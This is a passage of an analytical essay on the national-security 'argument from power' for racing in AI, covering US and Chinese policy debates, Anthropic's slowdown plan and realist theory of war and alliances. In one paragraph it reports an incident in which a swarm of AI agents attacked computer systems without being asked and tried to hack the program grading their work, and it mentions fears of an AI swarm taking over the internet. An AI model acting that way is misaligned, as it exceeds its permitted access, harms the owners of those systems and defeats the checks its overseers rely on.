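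Trump also denied that there was much to fear. He told reporters that unnamed "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The argument from power is meant for people who accept that a technology is dangerous and want to build it anyway, so it is unnecessary if AI is safe. It is also odd to believe that a technology will decide which country wins and that nothing much can go wrong with it. Trump seems to have answered that winning would itself help with the risks.

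In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this makes the race a matter of survival and brings in premise 5. But the same report quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If both men are right to be afraid, survival is a reason both to hurry and to wait. Premise 5 can't settle which reason is stronger until somebody compares the two dangers, and Bessent's phrase, taken literally, rules out that comparison.

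Critics outside the government made a more detailed case against the slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that a country could win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, that the rest of the world builds on. He argued that Amodei's plan threatened both. The plan calls for inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but these do not fit with software that anyone may copy. He added that China was already ahead in open models and that people had downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

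These two kinds of winning support different conclusions. If developing countries rely on Chinese software, China gains influence and customers. The United States would dislike that but could survive it, and might later win them back. Only the race to superintelligence has the stakes that premise 5 requires. Leavy's evidence about downloads concerns the spread of software, so it can't show that slowing down would put the United States at China's mercy.

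### Slow down, but stay ahead

Amodei has long accepted part of the argument. He says Anthropic builds AI because holding back would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which is premise 4. In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic put democratic leadership first among its priorities, so that authoritarian states could not use AI for "global military dominance".

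Two things changed Amodei's mind about speed. One was that, by his account, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build the next models. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

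He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

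The argument from power also limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts Amodei's view that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies are six months ahead, a four-month pause leaves them two months ahead, but an eight-month pause puts them two months behind. Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He predicted that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if they escaped those risks, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A bigger lead would also allow more time for safety work.

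This is more coherent than it may look, because a person can believe that AI is dangerous in anyone's hands and more dangerous in some hands than in others. Amodei also wants to use the lead to be more cautious, not to go faster. But his calculation about months works only if Chinese companies advance at the same speed whatever American companies do. Anthropic says in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by "distillation", which means copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. If so, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, much as York thought that the Soviet hydrogen bomb owed something to the American test of 1952. The lead would then allow a longer pause than Amodei's calculation suggests.

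In its May paper, Anthropic asked for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argued that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to skip precautions, and that talks with China about safety go best when the United States is far ahead. The point about precautions is plausible, but the one about talks is harder to accept. On Bosworth's reading of the Athenian envoys, states settle fairly when each has a pressing reason to settle, and a large lead might remove the leader's reason. The leader would still have a reason to talk if it feared losing control of its own systems, as Amodei does. But the other side would have to believe that this fear was real and that the leader was not simply asking a rival to stay behind.

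Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei treats advanced AI as possibly uncontrollable when writing about safety and as an obedient tool of governments when writing about China. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. A lead meant to provide safety could then bring on an attack. Anthropic is careful about whether any lead in AI would be large enough to justify such fears. Unlike Trump's slogan, its paper says that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

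Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this as proof that Amodei was agitating for a cold war over AI. Shultz ignores the third step of Amodei's plan, but does identify a reason to oppose Chinese leadership that the argument from power does not supply. Anthropic objects partly because the Communist Party uses AI to censor and watch its own people. That is a serious moral reason to want someone else to lead, but it is not a claim about American survival, since a government can be cruel at home without being able or willing to conquer anyone abroad.

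### The argument against regulation

Most people who oppose AI regulation on grounds of power argue that rules take time the country cannot spare, not that safety is worthless. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Hegseth applied nearly the same belief to the armed forces in his January 2026 sentence about imperfect alignment.

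The law professor Abiri collects earlier examples of the argument. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI, advising the government on its AI plans, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

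Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, regulation slows companies down substantially, and going faster makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This shows that leads are easily lost, but people who want to race can use the same figures to argue that a country whose rival is two per cent behind can't risk any delay. Anthropic adds that companies with more computing power can now use AI to make better AI, so a short lead might grow.

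Abiri argues that rules need not slow companies down, citing environmental standards, which did not ruin the car industry and "created Tesla and BYD". Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. But a car company has years to recover the cost of a cleaner engine. In a contest that people measure in months, a month of testing before release sets a company back, even if the testing is worth doing.

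Abiri's strongest objection is to the idea that speed makes a country safer, because this objection rests on the racers' own standard of national security. Without oversight, dangerous abilities spread to everybody, including the country's enemies, so a state that removes its safeguards to stay ahead of one rival may equip many others. Abiri expects the harm to come first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then through help with biological weapons, and in the long run through systems that no government can control. Abiri doesn't show that every rule helps, and some surely only waste time. But the objection shifts the question from how much a rule slows companies to whether the risk it removes is greater than the risk of falling behind.

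The argument also has a gap when people apply it to companies instead of states. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, reported that Trump and the investor David Sacks, who has shaped much of his AI policy, defended minimal regulation after Amodei's essay appeared. Sacks told companies that were afraid of their own models to slow down by themselves and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei replies that one company slowing down would not be enough, because its competitors would carry on. This is premise 4 applied to firms. But firms in one country do not operate under anarchy, because Congress could bind all of them at once, which nobody can do to the United States and China. The argument from power might still count against a rule that slows the whole American industry, but it gives no reason to leave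 American companies racing against each other.

The administration does not apply the argument consistently either. Garekar notes that in June 2026 Trump signed an order letting companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. The same month, his administration used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Controls on chip sales to China are also regulation, and Anthropic defends them as necessary to stay ahead, so fear of a rival can be used to justify strict rules as well as loose ones.

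### Who gains

Many people in this debate stand to gain from what they say. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, says the risks are overblown, and a slowdown might reduce its sales. Hegseth's strategy brings his department money and frees it from rules it dislikes. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer a simple story.

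The advocates of slowing down have interests as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Sacks saw "regulatory capture", an early leader's attempt to get rules that hold back newer competitors. He added that companies feared lawsuits if their products helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack. Export controls also hurt Chinese developers whose models are often cheaper than American ones.

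Trump's suspicion was almost the reverse of Sacks's. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that their concern was a hoax. The two men can't both be right about the effect of the same rules. Sacks has found a motive for Anthropic's request if the rules would protect the company, but if they would ruin it, the request is evidence that the company means what it says. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also made a claim that is awkward for his own business, ranking AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments.

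A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain from it. An arms manufacturer may be right that an enemy is arming, and a company ahead in a race may be right that the race is dangerous. But the speaker's interest is a reason to ask for independent evidence. Such evidence matters most for premises 3 and 4, because much of what outsiders know about the size of the American lead and the intentions of Chinese companies comes from people who are selling something or defending a budget.

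### The Chinese version

A common saying in Chinese politics, *luohou jiu yao aida* ("the backward get beaten"), is close to the wording of Stalin's 1931 speech. Chinese speakers use it about the century after the First Opium War of 1839–42, in which Britain defeated China with better ships and guns and forced it to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, has repeated it. The saying expresses premises 1 and 2 from the position of Melos: the world did not protect China when it was weak, so China must not be weak again. Applied to AI, it implies that China has a duty to catch up. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

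Chinese officials also regularly say that the world must not return to the "law of the jungle", in which the strong prey on the weak. This is consistent with the saying, because a person can believe that the weak get beaten and also think it wrong. The threatened state's version of the argument requires both beliefs. Its weakness is that a state can comfortably hold this position even after it has become strong. China is now much more powerful than most of its neighbours, and some of them could repeat the saying about China.

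Beijing's public reply to Amodei made no appeal to power. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quoted Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. It also reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for a faster start on a system for managing AI's security risks. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), although Amodei does not speak for the US government and the president had just rejected his main proposal.

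The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, quoted three researchers who criticised the plan. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while asking for measures to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as the technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary firm and becomes "strategic infrastructure". This is a fair account of what happens when governments believe premise 3. Other governments will treat such a company as part of its country's arsenal, even when its chief executive is asking everyone to slow down.

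Within days, Trump had described the slowdown as a conspiracy that benefited China, Chinese state media had called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments had said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Sakharov thought that Moscow would have seen an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb as a trick or as stupidity. Beijing likewise saw Amodei's plan as a trick, while Leavy thought it was close to stupid. China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei was not proposing that the United States give up its lead, and he had asked Washington to keep the best chips from China.

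## Premise 1: power decides what happens between unequal states

Trump and Amodei disagree about whether to slow AI down, but both assume that a country that falls far behind will be at the mercy of the leading country. That assumption comes from premise 1, which combines three claims: stronger states usually get their way, rules do not restrain them, and weaker states can do no better than comply. People who make the threatened state's version of the argument rely mostly on the first claim, because it describes what they fear. The strong state's version needs the claim that rules do not restrain strong states.

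### How often the stronger side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars between very unequal opponents. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He called a war asymmetric if the stronger side was still at least five times as strong. By this measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965.

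Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title covers 200 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the stronger side won 71.5 per cent. But its advantage shrank over time. The weaker side won 11.8 per cent of these wars between 1800 and 1849, 20.5 per cent between 1850 and 1899, 34.9 per cent between 1900 and 1949, and 51.2 per cent between 1950 and 1999.

These figures probably overstate how well the weak do. Because Arreguín-Toft multiplies population by troops, a state needs only a little over three times its enemy's number of each to pass his threshold, far less than the gap between Athens and Melos. He also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. And many of the later wars were for independence from colonial rule, in which the loser withdrew and carried on much as before. Arreguín-Toft accepts that colonial wars may be a special case, but replies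 that whatever made them special was enough to outweigh a large advantage in power.

His own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger won 76 per cent of the time. When their strategies differed, the weaker won 63 per cent. Those wars lasted longer, nearly five years on average rather than less than three, and delay hurts a government that has promised its people a quick victory. In Vietnam, American troops were so good at destroying regular units in open battle that the North put more of its resources into guerrilla fighting.

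Strategy explains the outcomes of individual wars better than it explains why weaker sides have won more often over time. Opponents used different kinds of strategy in 5.9 per cent of asymmetric wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and in 22.2 per cent between 1950 and 1998. If success rates had stayed the same both for wars with similar strategies and for wars with different ones, that change would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from about 26 per cent to about 33 per cent. The actual rise was much larger, so something else must have changed too.

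In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack proposed a different explanation. He argued that a great power's survival is not at stake in a war against a much weaker opponent, so the war has to compete with its government's other priorities. If victory doesn't come quickly, opposition grows at home. The weaker side may be fighting for its existence, so it can put the war first. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a great deal is at stake. In 1899 Britain went to war with two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed that its empire depended on India and that India depended on the sea route around the Cape. He adds that unequal stakes can't explain why the weak did better over time, since the stakes were already unequal in 1820.

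Mack's point still helps explain what "can" means in the Athenian envoys' sentence. In 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that forcing North Vietnam to its breaking point would amount to virtual genocide. The United States had the weapons to do it. Britain did eventually beat the Boers, after putting their families in concentration camps where as many as 28,000 women and children died. So what a strong state can do depends partly on what its leaders and voters are willing to let it do, and that varies much more than the size of its army.

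Counting wars also misses every case in which the weaker side gave in without a fight. In March 1939, for example, the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed away what remained of his country after the Germans threatened to bomb Prague. Governments tend to fight when they think they have a chance, so the weak states that fight probably have better prospects than weak states in general.

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has counted how often states hand over territory under threat. According to The National Interest, he found that threats alone had won territory only twice since 1945, while states had seized it 82 times. So governments very rarely give up land just because a stronger state demands it. They may give way more often over trade or military bases, where they have less to lose, but nobody keeps a full count. Some are never threatened because they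 already know what their neighbour will tolerate and act accordingly. This hidden deference is probably the best evidence for premise 1, but it is also the hardest to measure.

### Whether rules restrain the strong

Conquest became less common as decolonisation created dozens of small, poorly defended countries. If rules meant nothing to strong states, it should have become more common. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, reported that states had used force to change borders much less often in the previous half-century than before. The norm is the expectation that states will not change borders by force.

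In *State Death in the International System*, Tanisha Fazal (2004) found that violent state death, meaning the loss of a whole state through conquest and occupation, virtually ceased after 1945. The most vulnerable states had been buffer states, which lie between two rivals that each fear the other will take them first. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival. This counts against premise 1, because it suggests that a weak state away from such rivalries was often safer than a stronger one caught between rivals. Poland, for example, was one of the largest countries in Europe when its neighbours began to partition it in 1772.

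Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common after 1945 than earlier researchers thought. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, conquerors have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, a method called the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which introduces his new book, describes the same pattern in 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Some attackers miscalculated. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, it expected Britain to protest and negotiate, but Britain sent a fleet.

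Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war but have no general objection to taking territory. Norms may still be part of the reason that large conquests are likely to start wars. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, more than thirty countries joined the coalition that drove it out. Oil explains much of the American interest, but not why so many other governments wanted to be seen defending a border.

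Several other things changed at about the same time, and researchers have struggled to separate their effects. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, but most small states survived without them. Trade let rich countries get more cheaply what they had once conquered, but European countries also traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. Fazal, in *State Death*, largely credits the United States, which adopted the norm against conquest and had the power to impose it. If she is right, a strong state was enforcing the rule, and a weaker form of premise 1 still holds. Her 2022 essay *The Return of Conquest?* adds that Woodrow Wilson found it easier to defend other countries' borders because the United States had already finished its own expansion.

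O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, argues that a norm about territory is too narrow an explanation, because states have also largely stopped declaring war and signing peace treaties, and other governments often refuse to recognise conquests. He attributes all of these changes to war itself losing its legitimacy.

States also showed restraint before 1945. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, points out that European states took no territory from each other's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, though they came close, as when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898. In the same period they conquered much of Africa and Asia with great brutality, on the theory that "civilised" nations owed obligations only to each other. This resembles the envoys' doctrine that justice is for equals, except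 that Europeans did not decide who counted as an equal by strength alone. The rule protected even weak states if they were European, so Portugal and the Netherlands kept colonies they could never have defended against Britain.

Goettlich also cites Fazal's argument that the ban on conquest encouraged the United States to replace foreign governments instead of annexing their land. The United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 but left the country's borders unchanged. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president without seizing any territory. Strong states do adapt to rules, but sometimes by finding another way to get what they want.

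### Ukraine since 2022

Most post-war conquerors took small places and hoped to avoid a war. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an excerpt from a later essay by Fazal, calls Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. Russia had about 144 million people and 900,000 troops, against Ukraine's 41 million and 200,000. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, Russia was about eight times as strong.

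Arreguín-Toft's theory would have predicted a quick Russian victory, because both armies mostly used direct strategies. Russia failed to take Kyiv, and at the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine, including areas it had occupied since 2014. Ukraine had offset much of Russia's advantage by mobilising its population and using weapons and intelligence from abroad. Arreguín-Toft tested for outside support and found that strategy still mattered when the weaker side had none. But support can still make a great difference to a state fighting a conventional war, as it plainly did in Ukraine. He would count a stalemate as a Russian defeat, even if it left Ukrainians living under occupation.

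The norm against conquest did not stop the invasion, but it affected what followed. Russia staged referendums before it claimed to annex four Ukrainian provinces in September 2022, which suggests that it saw some value in appearing to act legally. The next month, 143 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn the annexation, and only five voted against.

The United States has since changed its position. In February 2025 it voted with Russia against a European-backed General Assembly resolution calling for Russian withdrawal. Trump has also talked of taking over Greenland, Canada and the Panama Canal. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) see such threats as a challenge to a principle dating from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. Fazal says the norm is already crumbling, and fears that other powers will be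 tempted to do the same if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other governments recognise the transfer. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the norm rather than abandon it.

If the United States stops defending other countries' borders, researchers may be able to tell how much the rule against conquest depended on American power. If large conquests remain rare, the other explanations will look more plausible. But one great power's attack on one neighbour is too little evidence to conclude either that a new age of conquest has begun or that the old restraint will hold.

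### Whether the weak have to comply

A state that cannot defend itself alone has two main choices. It can balance, by joining others against the state that threatens it, or bandwagon, by siding with that state in the hope of safety or a share of the gains. If premise 1 were right about the weak, weak states would normally bandwagon with a powerful neighbour.

The realist scholar Stephen Walt tested this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), a study of alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that states allied against a threatening state far more often than they sided with it. They judged the threat by a state's nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions as well as its strength, so they did not always oppose the most powerful one. A strong state that bullies its neighbours may therefore weaken itself by giving them a reason to combine. Walt allowed that very weak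 states are more likely to give in, particularly when the threat is close and no ally is available. Melos was in that position once Sparta declined to come to its aid.

Walt's evidence comes from a region where allies were easy to find, because the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for clients there. Other scholars have found more bandwagoning elsewhere. Randall Schweller pointed to states that join an aggressor for profit, as Italy and Hungary joined Nazi Germany. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that small European states had often tried to hide from a conflict or had joined the stronger side. So balancing is common, but a weak state can't count on being rescued.

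Compliance has its own risks. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, and territory from Finland as well. The three Baltic governments agreed. Soviet troops took over their countries the following June, and within a year the Soviet authorities had deported tens of thousands of people. Finland refused and fought. It lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its territory. After a second war it had to defer to Moscow in foreign policy for decades, but it kept its independence and its elected government.

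Finland had forests, a hard winter and a badly prepared enemy, so its example does not show that resistance is always the better choice. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940 and suffered much less than countries that fought on, though it regained its freedom only because other countries did fight. The Baltic case does show a problem within premise 1. A weak state that complies relies on the strong state's promise to leave it alone afterwards. If rules and promises do not bind the strong, the weak state has little reason to trust that promise. Carney made the same point at Davos when he said compliance would not bring safety.

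Recent events in Europe favour Walt's view. Finland and Sweden stayed out of military alliances during the Cold War and for three decades afterwards. Both applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Finland became a member in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. The Melians had warned Athens that other neutrals would react in roughly this way.

Carney's coalition of middle powers is an attempt to balance without relying on any great power. He proposed different groups of countries for different problems, including one to support Ukraine and another to link the European Union with a Pacific trade bloc. The Ukrainian group has done the most so far. After Washington cut back its aid in 2025, European governments and Canada paid for most of the outside help, but some of their money went on American weapons, which Washington could refuse to sell. Canada also sends most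 of its exports to the United States. Each member will be tempted to leave the burden to the others or to make a separate deal with the power it fears. The coalition can make bullying harder, but it is still far from able to do without the United States.

### How much of the premise survives

Stronger states get their way often enough that a weak and isolated country has good reason to be afraid. This part of premise 1 is true, and the threatened state's version of the argument can rely on it. The premise's claims about rules and compliance are only partly true. Rules have rarely stopped a determined great power, but they influence which states other countries will help and which conquests those countries will accept. Weak states often have better choices than surrender if they have outside support or can make an invasion slow and damaging to the invader.

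This evidence weakens the strong state's version more, because that version treats "what they can" as fixed by the state's power. What a strong state can do also depends on the losses a victory would involve, how hard the other side resists, and whether the state's own people and allies think the cause is legitimate. The United States found in Vietnam that adding power did little to change any of these. Even Athens, which took Melos easily, could not hold its empire once enough of its subjects and enemies acted together.

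A threatened state therefore does not always need the most powerful weapon available to be safe. It may be enough to be hard to conquer. But this conclusion comes from wars in which the attacker needed large armies and relied on soldiers, taxpayers and allies who could withhold their support. A technology that allowed a government to defeat other countries quickly, with few losses and without many people's cooperation, would remove most of the limits that have protected weak states.

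## Premise 2: without a world government, states must arm

Even a state that only wants to be hard to conquer needs weapons, or an ally who has them. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, but it has a defence treaty with the United States and much of Latin America. Iceland, which also has no army, belongs to NATO. In this mild form, premise 2 is close to a truism. The argument from power depends on a stronger form, in which anarchy, the absence of a world government, obliges a state to build a particular and very dangerous weapon. Realists, who have thought most about anarchy, disagree about how much arming it makes necessary.

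### How realists get from anarchy to arms

Hans Morgenthau, a refugee from Nazi Germany, did much to establish realism in the United States with *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He believed that people have a drive to dominate each other, and that world politics is the same drive on a larger scale. Jackson and Sørensen's textbook chapter *Realism* explains that classical realists like Morgenthau cared about ethics as well as power, and he wanted leaders to be prudent. But a constant drive to dominate can't explain why states fight at some times and not at others. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz remarked in 1959 that if human nature caused the war of 1914, it must also have caused the peace of 1910.

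Waltz left human nature out of his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and compared states to firms in a market. Nobody orders a firm to control its costs, but firms that don't tend to go bankrupt, and the survivors copy each other. Similarly, a state under attack has no police to call, so states that neglect their defences tend to suffer, and others learn from their example. Rough balances of power keep forming even if no government wants one. Waltz insisted that he was explaining this general pattern, not any one country's decisions. An economist can predict that careless firms will fail without knowing which machine a shoemaker should buy. In the same way, Waltz's theory doesn't establish whether a government should build a hydrogen bomb.

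John Mearsheimer wanted to explain what great powers decide to do as well. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he started from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is every great power's main goal.
5. Great powers are rational, so they think ahead and choose sensible strategies.

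Under these assumptions, even a state with no aggressive aims has reason to fear neighbours that are armed and whose plans it can't know. It has no one to call for help, so it has to protect itself. If it wants above all to survive and thinks ahead, it will notice that its neighbours are less likely to attack the stronger it is compared with them. It can't calculate how much strength will be enough in twenty years, when a rival may have grown richer or changed its government. So it takes more power whenever the expense and risk are acceptable, and it feels safe only as a hegemon, the one great power in its part of the world. Mearsheimer thinks the oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole globe.

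This is offensive realism, and if the theory is true, Hegseth's goal of "Military AI Dominance" makes good sense. Defensive realists start from much the same assumptions but think that seeking too much power provokes others, so restraint is often safer. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, both groups agree that states have to look after themselves but differ over whether states "satisfice", or settle for enough power. Waltz thought they usually should. Napoleonic France, Germany (twice) and imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions, and a coalition defeated each of them.

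Mearsheimer answers that coalitions form slowly because each member wants the others to do the fighting. He also cites a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. And the United States came to dominate its hemisphere, which made it safer than almost any great power before it. But most of those 63 wars were not attempts to dominate a region, and the United States expanded when no other great power was nearby. A country that wants to dominate AI today has a strong rival watching from the start, so the defensive realists' examples are closer to its situation.

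In *Mearsheimer's World*, Glenn Snyder called the theory "a major theoretical advance" but did not think it fully justified Mearsheimer's pessimism. He pointed out that if every great power wants more power, their fear of each other is well founded. But in the tragedy Mearsheimer described, states that want only to be safe end up fighting, which can happen only if some of them are mistaken about the others.

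### The security dilemma

In 1950 John Herz, another refugee from Germany, called that tragedy the "security dilemma", which is now its usual name. What one state does to be safe makes others less safe, so they respond in kind, and the first state then needs still more power. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described almost the same thing at about the same time. Herz was more hopeful than Butterfield, who saw no prospect that statesmen would ever overcome their suspicion of each other, according to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz.

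In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) developed the idea into a theory of when the problem is severe. One of his examples is Britain before the First World War, which needed a large navy to protect its trade, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany's fleet threatened Britain, but pointed out that the Germans knew their own trade and colonies were vulnerable to the British navy, whatever Britain intended.

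Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell their rivals' defensive weapons from offensive ones. If a dollar's worth of defences can stop more than a dollar's worth of attacking forces, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the competition dies down. But if striking first brings an advantage, a frightened state may attack to avoid being attacked. When states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a peaceful state can choose to buy only defensive weapons, and everyone gets a warning when an aggressor buys offensive ones.

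The worst case for peaceful states is when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones. They then have to arm, and perhaps behave, like aggressors. Jervis thought Europe came close to this before 1914, but only because its leaders misjudged the weapons. They remembered Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s and expected the next war to be similar. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender so heavily that, had the leaders known it, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. In most periods of history, defence has had the advantage but the two kinds of weapon have been hard to tell apart. Peaceful states can cope with this if they are patient. They are safest when defence has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart.

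Nuclear missiles show how much a weapon's design matters. An accurate land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the enemy's missiles before they are launched, so each side has to worry about how many the other has. Missiles on submarines are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines. Jervis argued that if both sides rely on them, each can build as many as it likes and the other need not respond. By the same reasoning, a shield over a country's cities, such as the Golden Dome that the Trump administration is building, looks offensive to its rivals because it might let that country attack without fear of retaliation.

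*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* qualifies Jervis's account with a model in which states do worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle, not when attack is easiest. In the model, a strong defensive advantage is still best for everyone, because attacking is hard and states can keep the peace with few weapons.

AI makes it harder to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, the second of Jervis's variables. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that a government can count a rival's tanks but can't easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better. An outsider would find it equally hard to tell whether a drone's software is meant for defending a border or crossing one. Scharre saw arguments on both sides about the first variable, whether attack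 or defence has the advantage. Drones in Ukraine have helped to keep the front lines static, because neither army can gather forces for an assault without being seen. If that lasts, AI weapons would create a security dilemma that careful states could manage, but if autonomous swarms later favour the attacker, they would create Jervis's worst case.

### When arming makes a state less safe

Starting in 1898, Germany followed premise 2 and built a battle fleet to make Britain treat it with more respect. Instead, it turned a possible friend into an enemy. Britain built more ships, settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and fought on their side in 1914. The German fleet spent most of the war in harbour.

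*When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser 2004) argues that if a state's situation really does require more weapons, building them is the best policy even if it provokes a war. But a build-up that is a poor match for the situation makes the state less secure and an unnecessary war more likely. Premise 2 was bad advice for Germany before the First World War, because Germany already had the strongest army in Europe and a long land border with France and Russia, and had little need of a fleet that frightened Britain. It would have been good advice for Britain and France in the 1930s, when they made the opposite mistake and were slow to rearm against Hitler.

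The rival's aims matter most. Glaser (2024) says in *Fear Factor* that the standard policy towards a greedy state, one that wants more than security, is deterrence. An insecure state is harder to handle, because a show of strength meant to deter it also confirms its fears. Chinese leaders sound insecure when they repeat that the backward get beaten, but China looks greedy to several of its neighbours, and it may be both. A government that treats every rival as greedy will avoid Britain's mistake of appeasement in the 1930s, but it risks repeating Germany's mistake of alarming an insecure rival.

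### Two games

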